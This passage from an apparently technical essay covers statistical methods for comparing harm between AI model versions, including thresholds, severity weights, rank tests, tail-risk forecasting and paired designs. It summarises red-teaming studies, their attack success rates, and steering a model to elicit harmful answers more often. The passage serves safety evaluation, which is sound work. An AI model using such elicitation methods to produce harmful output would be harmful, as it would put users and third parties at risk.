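The most direct remedy, as with the biorisk answers, is to compare the shares of answers above a threshold set in advance. The evaluator then doesn't need to know how much worse one catastrophe is than another, and the size of the largest value doesn't affect the result. With rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, 23,500 transcripts per version would contain about 24 catastrophes from the old version and 47 from the new one. An even split is nearly the best, since dividing the transcripts in proportion to the standard deviations would require only about 3% fewer transcripts.

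Grading 47,000 transcripts by hand is impractical, so a model usually has to screen them, and its mistakes matter when catastrophes are this rare. If the screening model wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the observed rates become about 0.2% and 0.3%, and the requirement rises to about 39,000 transcripts per version. People could remove the false alarms by checking the few hundred flagged answers, but that check would not find catastrophes the screening model missed.

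An evaluator who cares about both typical and catastrophic harm can run this threshold comparison alongside a rank test, each at a 2.5% significance level, to keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The threshold comparison then needs about 28,500 transcripts per version.

### Severity weights

Weights make it possible to compare expected harm itself. The evaluator assigns each outcome a number that represents how bad it is, then compares the averages. In the invented example, let trivial harms range evenly from 0 to 1. The sample size then depends on the weight of a catastrophe:

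| Weight of a catastrophe | Transcripts per version |
|---|---|
| 2 | 604,000 |
| 10 | 38,000 |
| 100 | 23,600 |

Once the weight is large, the trivial harms no longer add meaningful noise, and the comparison costs about the same as a threshold comparison.

The number of transcripts needed rises again if catastrophes vary widely in severity. It is then roughly 23,500 × (1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of their severity divided by its mean. Suppose severity follows a Pareto distribution, in which the share of catastrophes worse than x is proportional to x^(−α). At an α of 2.5, the evaluator needs about 42,000 transcripts per version, and at 2.1 about 136,000. At 2 or below, the variance is infinite and the formula no longer applies.

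The choice of weights can also determine the result. Stroke researchers have tried weighting their disability scale, because one step on it may matter far more to patients than another. *Health Utility Weighting of the Modified Rankin Scale* (Rebchuk, O'Neill and colleagues, 2020) applied nine published sets of weights, all based on the same quality-of-life questionnaire, to 18 major stroke trials. In three trials, the result was significant under some sets but not others. Two other trials had originally reported significant benefits, but these were not significant under any of the nine sets. The change from a two-way outcome to a weighted one may explain part of that difference.

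The published weights differed most for the worse outcomes, and weights for harm are likely to do the same. Evaluators should therefore agree on the weights before they see any grades, and report whether other reasonable weights would change the verdict.

### Trimmed and log-scale means

Statisticians often handle heavy tails by dropping the most extreme values or taking logarithms. Both methods stabilize an average by reducing the influence of extreme values, so they suit an evaluator who wants to know about typical harm.

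A log scale works well in the epilepsy example because halving every count shifts the logarithms by a nearly constant amount. A t-test on the logarithm of one plus the count needs about 48 patients, the same as the rank test. The log scale works poorly in the catastrophe example. If trivial harms have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 log scale, and a catastrophe is 100,000 times as bad as a typical trivial harm, comparing log-scale means requires about 180,000 transcripts per version. Trimming is worse, because dropping the top 1% of scores removes every catastrophe from both versions.

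Health economists have faced this choice with medical costs, which are zero for many patients and very high for a few. Mihaylova, Briggs and colleagues (2010), in *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs*, explain that medical statisticians traditionally used rank tests for such data, but policy makers need the mean. A health service pays the total bill, which is the mean multiplied by the number of patients. Likewise, the total harm from a deployed model is the mean harm per conversation multiplied by the number of conversations.

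Mihaylova and colleagues also warn that a difference between log-scale means doesn't directly give the difference in costs. Converting it back requires assumptions about the shape of the distribution, which can fail when the two groups differ in spread. Zeros have no logarithm, and adding a constant before taking logs, as in the epilepsy calculation, is arbitrary and has performed poorly in cost studies. For large samples, where averages are nearly normally distributed, Mihaylova and colleagues prefer simple methods based on the untransformed mean.

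### Forecasting rare behaviour

When even 47,000 transcripts would contain no catastrophes, an evaluator can try to extrapolate from milder signs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this using the probability that a query produces a harmful answer. Even if every answer in a test was safe, one query may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer and another a one-in-a-million chance.

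The researchers convert each probability q to a score, −log(−log q). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that at high enough scores, the log of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how risky the worst query will be in a much larger deployment.

In tests that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding whether a behaviour is likely to appear at all, but too imprecise to compare two similar versions. Forecasts of how often queries would exceed a set level of risk had a typical error of a factor of about six, so a doubling between versions would be too small to detect.

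The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and they assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the evaluator. Some forecasts also require many samples. The researchers could calculate the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, but to cover all harmful answers, they had to sample at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, at least a million in all, and search them for keywords.

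Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of answers needed per query. They sample from a copy of the model whose internal activity they have altered so that it gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer is then weighted by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the copy's probability. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

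Their results also show that a small test can miss a difference between models. When asked once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

However, importance sampling reduces only the noise between answers to the same query, and the differences between queries are large. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one version raised Phi-4's chance of answering harmfully from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluator therefore still needs many queries. The method also requires a judge that reliably recognises harm and access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

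For still rarer events, the estimates may be biased, and the best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested several methods on small models, using outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their own method was less biased than the strongest existing one, and it was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. The existing method tended to overestimate, so it was the better choice when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

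Overestimating harm errs on the side of caution in an audit of a single model. In a comparison, it can create or hide a difference if it affects one version more than the other. Before relying on such estimates, an evaluator should check them for both versions on harms common enough to count directly.

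## GPT-4o and GPT-5: mild harm rises while extreme harm falls

The choice between ranks, averages and counts of the worst outcomes matters for ordinary harm grades as well as for rare catastrophes. In the ratings that Ford and colleagues collected, GPT-5 gives mildly harmful answers more often than GPT-4o and extremely harmful ones less often. GPT-5 is worse when the two versions are compared by ranks but clearly better when they are compared by their share of extremely harmful answers.

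### How Appen collected the grades

Ford and colleagues work at Appen, a company that supplies training data and human ratings to AI developers. Their 726 prompts came from 26 professional red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. The prompts ask for help with illegal activities (334), unethical ones (256) or disinformation (136). Half combine text with an image, and each of these has a text-only equivalent.

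In the first phase, the prompts went to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. In the second, the same prompts went to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Annotators graded the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the 11,852 ratings of GPT-4o and the 8,712 ratings of GPT-5.

| Harm grade | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-4o, this grade or worse | GPT-5, this grade or worse |
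|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not at all harmful) | 80.75% | 73.39% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 (mildly) | 4.01% | 13.89% | 19.25% | 26.61% |
| 3 (moderately) | 5.81% | 7.24% | 15.24% | 12.72% |
| 4 (very) | 4.24% | 4.04% | 9.42% | 5.48% |
| 5 (extremely) | 5.18% | 1.43% | 5.18% | 1.43% |

These shares come from the study's table of raw counts, which is safer to use than the success rates in its text. The text gives a success rate below 7% for attacks on GPT-4o with either kind of prompt, but 19% of GPT-4o's ratings in the table are above grade 1, which matches the overall rate in the appendix.

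Ford and colleagues analyse the ratings with a cumulative link mixed model. It treats each grade as a band on a continuous scale of harmfulness and estimates how far each AI model and prompt type moves answers along that scale. It also adjusts separately for each prompt and each annotator, so that a provocative prompt or a strict annotator doesn't look like a difference between AI models.

The estimated odds of a worse grade are about four times as high for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o on prompts with images, and about half as high on text-only prompts. Ford and colleagues report that the fitting procedure did not fully converge, so these estimates are approximate.

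This kind of analysis also usually assumes proportional odds, but in the raw counts the odds ratio falls from 1.52 for any harm to 0.81 for moderate harm or worse, 0.56 for the top two grades and 0.27 for extreme harm. Some of this pattern may come from combining two prompt types whose results moved in opposite directions, and the published counts don't separate them.

### Three verdicts from one set of grades

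An evaluator planning a new comparison could use these shares as pilot data. The calculations below assume equal groups of independent transcripts, one grade per transcript, a 5% significance level and 80% power. In the real data, each answer received several ratings and the panel of annotators changed between the phases, so the shares are less certain than if they came from 20,564 independent ratings.

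By ranks, GPT-5 is worse, with p = 0.526. The placement standard deviations are 0.221 for GPT-4o and 0.205 for GPT-5, and the tie-corrected σ is 0.212. The formula of Happ and colleagues gives a total of about 2,065 transcripts:

N = (1.96 × 0.2123 + 0.84 × 0.2129)² / (0.25 × 0.0262²) ≈ 2,065

GPT-5's average grade is slightly better than GPT-4o's, at 1.46 against 1.49, but the difference is so small that a comparison of means would need about 19,800 transcripts from each version to detect it. GPT-5 has a clearly smaller share of extreme harm, and 357 transcripts from each version would be enough to show that. The next table adds the other possible cutoffs.

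| Target | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Safer version | Transcripts per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative effect (rank test) | p = 0.526 | GPT-4o | 1,033 |
| Mean grade | 1.49 to 1.46 | GPT-5 | 19,800 |
| Any harm | 19.2% to 26.6% | GPT-4o | 511 |
| Moderate harm or worse | 15.2% to 12.7% | GPT-5 | 2,972 |
| Very or extremely harmful | 9.4% to 5.5% | GPT-5 | 693 |
| Extremely harmful | 5.2% to 1.4% | GPT-5 | 357 |

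The mean grade falls by only 0.029 because its change is the sum of the changes at the four cuts, which partly cancel. The share of answers with any harm rises by 0.074, while the shares above the other three cuts fall by 0.025, 0.039 and 0.037.

By contrast, the rank test tends to rate GPT-5 as more harmful because, as in the kidney trial, it mainly detects a change in how many answers are harmful at all. The rise in any harm adds 0.037 to p. Only 5% of pairs contain two harmful answers, and in those pairs GPT-5's answer is usually the milder one, which subtracts 0.011. Because these effects partly cancel, the rank test needs twice as many transcripts as a plain comparison of any harm.

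Even with 1,033 transcripts from each version, the two tests would usually give significant results that seem to contradict each other. The rank test would have an 80% chance of finding GPT-5 worse, and the comparison of extreme harm would have a more than 99% chance of finding it better. Both results would be correct, because the first reflects the rise in mild harm and the second reflects the fall in extreme harm.

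Opposing changes can also make a sample-size calculation inaccurate if it uses only the null variance. Phaibulpanich constructed 44 scenarios in which a treatment helps most patients but is toxic for some, and in 23 of them this calculation gave too few patients, by at most 9%. For the two GPT versions the shortfall is under 1%, so using the null variance alone has little effect on the rank test's total.

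### When distributions cross

Two grade distributions cross when one version has the larger share of transcripts above some cuts and the smaller share above others. In many comparisons, the distributions don't cross. Bürkner and colleagues describe a trial of aspirin to prevent colorectal adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the aspirin group, 17% of patients had at least one new adenoma, 6% at least two and 3% at least three. In the placebo group, the shares were 27%, 12% and 5%. Aspirin did better at every cut, so it would look better whichever target an evaluator chose.

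GPT-5 has a larger share of transcripts with at least mild harm than GPT-4o, but a smaller share with moderate harm or worse. Which version has the higher mean severity therefore depends on the numbers assigned to the harm levels. GPT-5 has the lower mean if the levels are equally spaced, but the higher mean if the step from no harm to mild harm is more than about 1.4 times as large as each later step.

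Kaiser and Lepinteur propose a measure of how far a set of labels departs from equal steps. It is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. The smallest departure that makes the two GPT means equal is 0.09, which corresponds to labels of about 1, 2.26, 3.20, 4.10 and 5. Labels this close to evenly spaced are hard to rule out, so GPT-5's small advantage in mean grade deserves little weight.

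The comparison favours GPT-5 much more strongly when the labels for the severe grades are further apart. If the five grades are labelled 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, GPT-5's mean is 2.75 and GPT-4o's is 4.10, and about 507 transcripts per version would be enough to detect the difference. An evaluator who believes that extreme harm is many times worse than mild harm therefore gets a clear result, but that result depends on the belief as much as on the grades.

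Economists have had the same argument about happiness surveys. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, treat each answer category as an interval on an unseen continuous scale. They argue that in large samples two groups' estimated distributions on that scale almost always cross, so some order-preserving transformation of the scale reverses which group has the higher mean. For example, whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether the analyst assumes that happiness is normally or log-normally distributed.

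Their objection applies only to averages on the unseen scale. Kaplan and Zhao (2025) show in *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* that percentiles can still be compared if both groups use the same boundaries between grades. An order-preserving transformation can change the value of a percentile, but it never changes which of two percentiles is higher.

Percentiles describe the difference between the GPT versions more informatively than any average. The median answer is harmless for both. At the 80th percentile of severity, GPT-4o's answer is still harmless and GPT-5's is mildly harmful. At the 95th, GPT-4o's answer is extremely harmful and GPT-5's is one grade lower. Kaplan and Zhao prove that when the order reverses in this way, the spreads must differ. Here, the distance in underlying severity between the 80th and 95th percentiles is larger for GPT-4o, whatever the true sizes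 of the steps between grades.

When one group does better at some percentiles and worse at others, they write that "people may reasonably disagree about which is better". A company worried about frequent minor complaints might prefer GPT-4o, and one worried about irreversible harm might prefer GPT-5. Collecting more transcripts would make the estimates of both kinds of harm more precise but would not settle which kind matters more.

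### Choosing the target before grading

An evaluator who chooses a target after seeing the grades can conclude that either model is more harmful. This freedom is common in safety testing. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grading model.

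Wan and colleagues also show how much a cutoff can matter. They had one judge model score 1,040 answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did. In another comparison, one automated classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable than Llama-3 and another rated it as less vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference.

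Ford and colleagues' main result for the GPT models also depends on the cutoff for success. They report that attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o, but they count mild harm (grade 2) as success, even though their scale describes it as negligible. Just over half of GPT-5's harmful ratings are grade 2. Annotators also disagreed most often about whether an answer belonged in grade 1 or grade 2, which is the boundary this result depends on. With a cutoff at grade 3, attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o.

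The best target depends on the decision it will inform. If only severe or irreversible harm would delay a release, the target should be the share of answers in the top grade or the top two. Combining the top two requires nearly twice as many transcripts here, but the result depends less on how graders separate "very" from "extremely" harmful. If users would abandon a product over frequent minor harm, the natural target is the share of answers with any harm. The rank test suits an evaluator who expects a general shift along the scale and has no reason to single out one cutoff. A mean is appropriate only if the evaluator can justify the distances between the grades.

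Ford and colleagues give refusals grade 1, the same as harmless answers that engage with the prompt. Standard refusals account for about 63% of GPT-4o's ratings and 0.4% of GPT-5's. Leaving them out would change p from 0.526 to 0.346, a large advantage for GPT-5. But GPT-4o refused many of the prompts that GPT-5 answered, so leaving out refusals would repeat the selection error of comparing only unsafe answers. A comparison of harm should therefore include them. Ford and colleagues also recommend reporting refusals as a separate outcome, because a model that refuses nearly everything is harmless but not very useful.

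The mix of prompts is also part of the target. According to the study's appendix, the success rate of attacks with images rose from 9% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, while the rate for text-only attacks fell from 30% to 26%. With prompts divided evenly between the two types, the share of answers with any harm rose overall, but it would have fallen if fewer than about 18% of the prompts had included an image. An evaluator should match the mix to the model's expected use or set a separate target for each type.

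Before grading starts, the evaluator can write down the prompts, how to treat refusals, the cutoff or weights, the test, and the smallest change that would affect the decision. The target doesn't have to be the one that needs the fewest transcripts. In the GPT example, testing for extreme harm takes few transcripts only because it fell by almost three quarters, which an evaluator wouldn't know in advance.

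### What several targets cost

Some evaluators will care about more than one target. Dividing the 5% significance level equally among the tests, as in the catastrophe example, is known as the Bonferroni correction, and Ford and colleagues use it for their comparisons between models. A stricter level needs a larger sample for the same power:

| Number of targets | Significance level for each | Extra transcripts |
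|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 2 | 2.5% | 21% |
| 3 | 1.67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 42% |

The same graded transcripts can be used for every target, so the evaluator needs only as many as the target that needs the most. For the GPT versions, a rank test and a comparison of extreme harm, each at 2.5%, would need about 2,500 transcripts instead of 2,065. Adding the mean grade as a third target would raise the total to more than 50,000, nearly all of them needed only to detect a difference of 0.03 grades.

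Holm's method, which Wan and colleagues use, often requires fewer transcripts. With two targets, it tests the more significant result at 2.5% and, if that passes, the other at 5%. With 2,066 transcripts, the comparison of extreme harm would pass the stricter test about 99% of the time, so the rank test would almost always keep its full 5% level. The extra target would therefore require almost no additional transcripts.

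The evaluator needs no correction for multiple testing if they will call an update safer only when every target improves. A false verdict then requires a false alarm on every target that has not really improved, which is no more likely than a false alarm on a single one. This rule lowers power, though, because two independent tests with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time. Raising each to 90% brings the joint power to 81% and takes about a third more transcripts. Under this rule, GPT-5 would not count as safer than GPT-4o if the rate of any harm were one of the targets, however large the sample.

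### All four model families

The same calculations for the other three families show how unusual the GPT pair is. Arrows point from the old version to the new one, and the totals are for the rank test with equal groups.

| Model pair | Any harm | Extreme harm | p | κ | Total transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19.2% → 26.6% | 5.2% → 1.4% | 0.526 | 0.93 | 2,065 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 10.7% → 19.1% | 1.8% → 1.5% | 0.541 | 1.22 | 590 |
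| Pixtral 12B → Large | 62.4% → 54.9% | 22.5% → 13.6% | 0.441 | 0.91 | 676 |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 38.6% → 33.9% | 12.7% → 8.7% | 0.474 | 0.95 | 2,825 |

The Pixtral and Qwen updates reduce harm at every threshold, so the newer versions have lower mean harm whatever numbers are assigned to the grades, as long as their order is kept. The Claude distributions cross, but only slightly and only at the top grade. Even if all the ratings were independent, the fall in extreme harm would be 1.5 standard deviations from zero, and confirming it would take about 37,000 transcripts per version. The newer Claude would have the lower mean harm only if the last step on the scale were more than 46 times as large as each of the others. For practical purposes, the newer Claude gives more harmful answers on these prompts, though it remains among the safest of the eight models.

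Standard refusals make up 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o, but only 12.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These counts don't support Ford and colleagues' explanation that Claude's harm grades are low because it refuses often.

The values of p for the GPT and Qwen pairs are almost equally far from 0.5, but the Qwen comparison needs 37% more transcripts because fewer of its grades tie at harmless. The Claude comparison needs fewer transcripts than the Pixtral one, even though its p is closer to 0.5, because more of its grades tie at harmless.

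If both versions answered each of the 726 prompts once, an evaluator would have 1,452 transcripts. If these were independent, they would be more than enough for the Claude and Pixtral comparisons, but the rank test would have about 65% power for the GPT pair.

The variance ratio hardly changes the best division of transcripts in any of the four families. For the Brunner-Munzel test, the best share of transcripts for the old version is 1/(1 + κ), which is 52% for GPT, 45% for Claude, 52% for Pixtral and 51% for Qwen. The largest saving is for Claude, where moving from an even split to 45/55 reduces the total from 585 transcripts to 579.

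For the rank test, Happ and colleagues' formula puts the best split within 1.5 percentage points of even in every family. The formula holds the null variance fixed as the split changes, but in a real test the variance depends on the mix of transcripts through the tie correction. Taking more transcripts from the version that is more often harmless creates more ties, which lowers the null variance. Accounting for this moves the best split to about 53/47 for both GPT and Claude, which for Claude is the opposite direction from the one given by κ. Equal groups still need at most 0.3% more transcripts than the best split, so the correction doesn't matter in practice.

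The choice of target can affect the split more than κ does. If the evaluator compares only extreme harm, using a test that estimates each version's variance separately, the best split takes about 65% of the transcripts from GPT-4o, because its share of extreme answers is larger and therefore more variable. This reduces the total from 708 transcripts with an equal split to 649. If the evaluator expected extreme harm to fall but the update had instead raised it from 1.4% to 5.2%, the same 65% split would need 907 transcripts.

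## o3 and GPT-5 on the same prompts: pairing, repeated answers and several graders

The sample sizes calculated so far assume independent transcripts with one grade each. In OpenAI's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, however, both models answered the same prompts several times each, and several people rated some of the answers. Sharing prompts reduces the number of transcripts an evaluator needs, but a repeated answer or an extra rating usually adds less information than a new transcript.

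### OpenAI's two sets of grades

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* uses about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. o3 and GPT-5 each answered every prompt four times, which makes about 36,000 answers per model. Reasoning models judged whether the answers were safe and graded their harm from 0 (negligible) to 3 (high).

Human reviewers also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. For each prompt, three to five reviewers saw one answer from each model side by side, in random order and without the models' names, and rated the safety of each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). The average was 2.46 for o3 and 2.59 for GPT-5, and GPT-5 received the lowest rating half as often as o3. Given the published standard errors of 0.0113 and 0.0095, the difference is 8.7 times its standard error, and it was significant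 under Welch's t-test.

Those standard errors are too small for 2,000 independent values per model. About 85% of o3's ratings were 2 or 3. Given the mean of 2.46, their standard deviation must be between 0.74 and 1.07, so a standard error of 0.0113 implies between 4,300 and 9,000 independent ratings. The researchers therefore seem to have counted each reviewer's rating as separate evidence, which overstates the evidence because people who rate the same answer tend to agree. Welch's test also ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts, and this usually understates the evidence.

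The conclusion doesn't depend on these choices. Even if the four or so reviewers of each answer had always agreed, the difference would still be 4.3 standard deviations from zero. But someone using the results to plan a smaller study could badly misjudge how many prompts it needs. For 80% power, the t-test would need about 210 prompts if all the ratings were independent, and about 840 if reviewers always agreed.

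Errors of this kind are common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### What shared prompts save

When both versions answer the same prompts, an unusually provocative set tends to raise the harm grades of both, so the comparison depends less on which prompts the evaluator chose.

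Placements show how much this saves. With one answer per version to each of n prompts, chance errors in the estimated p come from the average difference between the new answer's placement and the old answer's. The variance is therefore that of a difference between two correlated values:

variance of the estimated p = (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2·r·σ₁·σ₂) / n

Here r is the correlation between the placements of the two answers to the same prompt. If r is 0, this is the formula for independent samples. If the two placement standard deviations are equal, sharing prompts multiplies both the variance and the number of transcripts needed by 1 − r. A comparison that needs 1,000 transcripts per version with separate prompts would need 700 shared prompts at an r of 0.3.

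The evaluator has to use a paired analysis to get the full saving, because the ordinary rank test is still calculated with the larger variance. At an r of 0.5, the ordinary test's false-alarm rate would be about 0.6% instead of 5%, and with that test, using the same prompts would reduce the number of transcripts needed by only 17% instead of 50%.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the saving from pairing for more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. On many of these tests, the variance of the difference between two models was about equal to the variance of one model's scores. Independent samples would give twice that variance, so r is about 0.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models must be about 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level in an unpaired test, and about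 8 points in a paired test.

All of Wang's data concern correctness, and the correlation may be lower for harm. The mixed model that Ford and colleagues fitted to the Appen ratings gives a rough estimate for harm. On the model's underlying scale, the variance is 2.32 between prompts and 0.36 between annotators, and the remaining variance is 3.29, as in any logistic model. So if two annotators rate different models' answers to the same prompt, their ratings have a correlation of 2.32/5.97, or 0.39, on that scale. For a harmless/harmful label, with GPT-4o's and GPT-5's shares of harmful answers, the correlation is about 0.22.

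At that correlation, the rank comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 would need about 800 shared prompts instead of 1,033 transcripts per version. With the 726 prompts that Appen used, its power would rise from 65% to about 75%. The true reduction in sample size may be smaller, because in the statistical model a provocative prompt is equally provocative for all eight AI models, but the update from GPT-4o to GPT-5 had opposite effects on image and text-only attacks.

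Pairing also divides the transcripts equally, because each prompt contributes one from each version. An equal split rarely requires many more transcripts than the best unpaired split. Even if κ is 2, the best unpaired split for the Brunner-Munzel test needs only 10% fewer transcripts than equal groups. Pairing gives a larger reduction once r exceeds 0.125.

### Paired tests for ordered grades

Several tests can use the pairing, but not all of them suit ordinal grades. The sign test does, because it uses only the order of the grades. It counts the prompts on which the new version's answer is worse and those on which it is milder, and leaves out ties. If the new version's answer is equally likely to be worse or milder, the two counts should differ only by chance. When the grades are just harmless or harmful, the sign test is the same as McNemar's test, which Microsoft's researchers used to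 compare models on shared prompts in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of each change. It subtracts the old grade from the new one, ranks the differences by absolute size, and compares the sum of ranks for increases with the sum for decreases. Despite its name, it therefore depends on the distances between grades as well as their order. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* illustrates the problem with a pain scale, on which the test treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. *Multiplication-Combination Tests for Incomplete Paired Data* (2018) calls the test "no test for ordinal data".

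An invented example shows how much this can matter. The new version's answer moves from grade 1 to grade 2 on 120 prompts and from grade 5 to grade 4 on 80 prompts. The table gives each test's result for the new version and how many standard deviations it is from no difference, using the usual labels and the alternative labels from the first section.

| Test | Labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Labels 1, 2, 7, 16, 41 |
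|---|---|---|
| Sign test | worse (2.8) | worse (2.8) |
| Signed-rank test | worse (2.8) | better (3.5) |
| Paired test of p = 0.5 | worse (2.9) | worse (2.9) |

With the usual labels, all the changes are one step, so they share the same rank. With the alternative labels, the changes from 5 to 4 are the largest and get the highest ranks, so the signed-rank test gives a significant result in the opposite direction.

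The signed-rank test has another weakness, even when the distances between grades are meaningful. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026) points out that the test assumes the differences are symmetric around zero. If an update causes many small increases in harm and a few large decreases, the test may give a significant result even though the average change is zero.

Microsoft's researchers used the signed-rank test to compare the severity of prompts with that of the responses. The choice of test hardly mattered, because 763 responses were milder than their prompts and only 40 were more severe. The split between two versions of the same model is likely to be much more even.

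The paired test of p = 0.5 uses the same relative effect as the earlier sections, and the evaluator still calculates p from all the grades. The standard error of p is now the standard deviation of the differences between the two placements on each prompt, divided by √n. This has the same form as the paired standard error that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) takes from Miller, with placements instead of scores.

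The sign test and the paired test of p can disagree. Suppose a third of prompts move from grade 1 to 2, a third from 2 to 3, and a third from 3 to 1. The new version is worse on two thirds of the prompts, so the sign test indicates that it is more harmful. But both versions have the same distribution of grades, so p is exactly 0.5. The paired test of p suits an evaluator who cares about the overall distribution of harm, while the sign test suits one who cares about how many prompts get a worse answer than before.

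An ordinal mixed model, like the one Ford and colleagues fitted, is more flexible because it can handle missing answers and unequal numbers of ratings. Its usual form assumes proportional odds, which fit the GPT versions poorly.

### Repeated answers and the design effect

Four answers to one prompt contain less information than answers to four different prompts, because a prompt that draws one harmful answer is likely to draw another. Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster. If each cluster has m observations and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of an average is larger than with independent observations by the design effect:

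design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

The design effect rises from 1 when ρ is 0, where each answer counts in full, to m when ρ is 1, where repeated answers add no information. With four answers per prompt and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so OpenAI's 36,000 answers per model would give as much information as about 14,400 independent ones.

The ordinary correlation ρ is not well defined for ordinal grades, because it depends on the numbers assigned to them. Tu and colleagues replace it with γ, the correlation between the ranks of two observations from the same cluster, where each observation is ranked among all the grades and tied grades share their middle rank. They show that 1 + (m − 1)·γ closely approximates the design effect for the rank test, except when γ is very large. An evaluator who uses separate prompts for the two versions can therefore calculate the sample size with Happ and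 colleagues' formula and multiply it by this factor.

*Sample Size Planning for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test with Clustered Data* (Sprünken, 2024) converts an ordinary correlation ρ from earlier numerical data to a rank correlation of (6/π)·arcsin(ρ/2), for planners who have only the former. The conversion makes little difference, changing 0.5 to 0.48 for example. A bad guess at the correlation matters much more. In simulations where 20 clusters were needed, Sprünken's sample size formula was off by 3 on average, while assuming perfect correlation within clusters was off by 18.

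When both versions answer the same prompts, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores across repetitions of a prompt. If a prompt provokes both versions, that effect cancels out. But if the new version is much worse than the old one on a particular prompt, it will probably be worse in every repetition, so the correlation can still be high. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) compares two ways of giving feedback to language models on 36 programming tasks, with 13 repetitions each. Across models and outcomes, the design effect for the paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so the 468 pairs were equivalent to between 38 and 195 independent ones, and at worst 13 repetitions of a task gave little more information than one.

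The easiest way to allow for all these correlations is to resample whole prompts. The evaluator draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the answers and grades for each one, recalculates p, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the standard deviation of p. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that resamples clusters this way. The library can also simulate the power of a comparison on shared questions, though for right and wrong answers rather than harm grades.

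The evaluator has to identify the clusters correctly. In Appen's data, for example, the safest unit to resample is an image prompt together with its text-only equivalent.

*Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Effects for Clustered Data* (2022) lists six earlier formal tests for clustered ranks and adds a method for clusters whose size is related to the outcome, as when a red teamer keeps asking for new answers until a harmful one appears. Counting every answer equally would then give too much weight to the prompts that the model handles safely. A remedy is to draw one answer per prompt at random, calculate p, and average the results over many such draws.

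*Accurate and efficient P-values for rank-based independence tests with clustered data* describes tests that rank observations only within their cluster. With four answers from each version, the evaluator ranks the eight answers to each prompt and adds up the new version's ranks across prompts. The test's variance is how much this sum would vary if the version labels were shuffled at random within each prompt. It doesn't include differences in the update's effect from prompt to prompt, so a significant result applies to the prompts tested and not necessarily to others like them.

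### When another rating adds little

The design effect also applies to several ratings of the same answer. A second rating removes some of the noise if graders often disagree, but adds little if they nearly always agree.

Ford and colleagues report agreement among annotators as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for GPT-5. The next table uses these values in place of ρ to show how much of a single rating's variance remains when the evaluator averages several ratings.

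| Ratings per answer | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 97% | 64% |
| 4 | 95% | 46% |
| 12 | 94% | 34% |

Extra ratings of the same GPT-4o answer add almost no information. Appen collected about 16 per answer, but the 11,852 ratings are equivalent to only about 770 independent ones. GPT-5's 8,712 ratings are equivalent to about 2,160. Even for GPT-5, new transcripts are a better use of money than second ratings if they cost the same, because doubling the number of transcripts would halve the variance.

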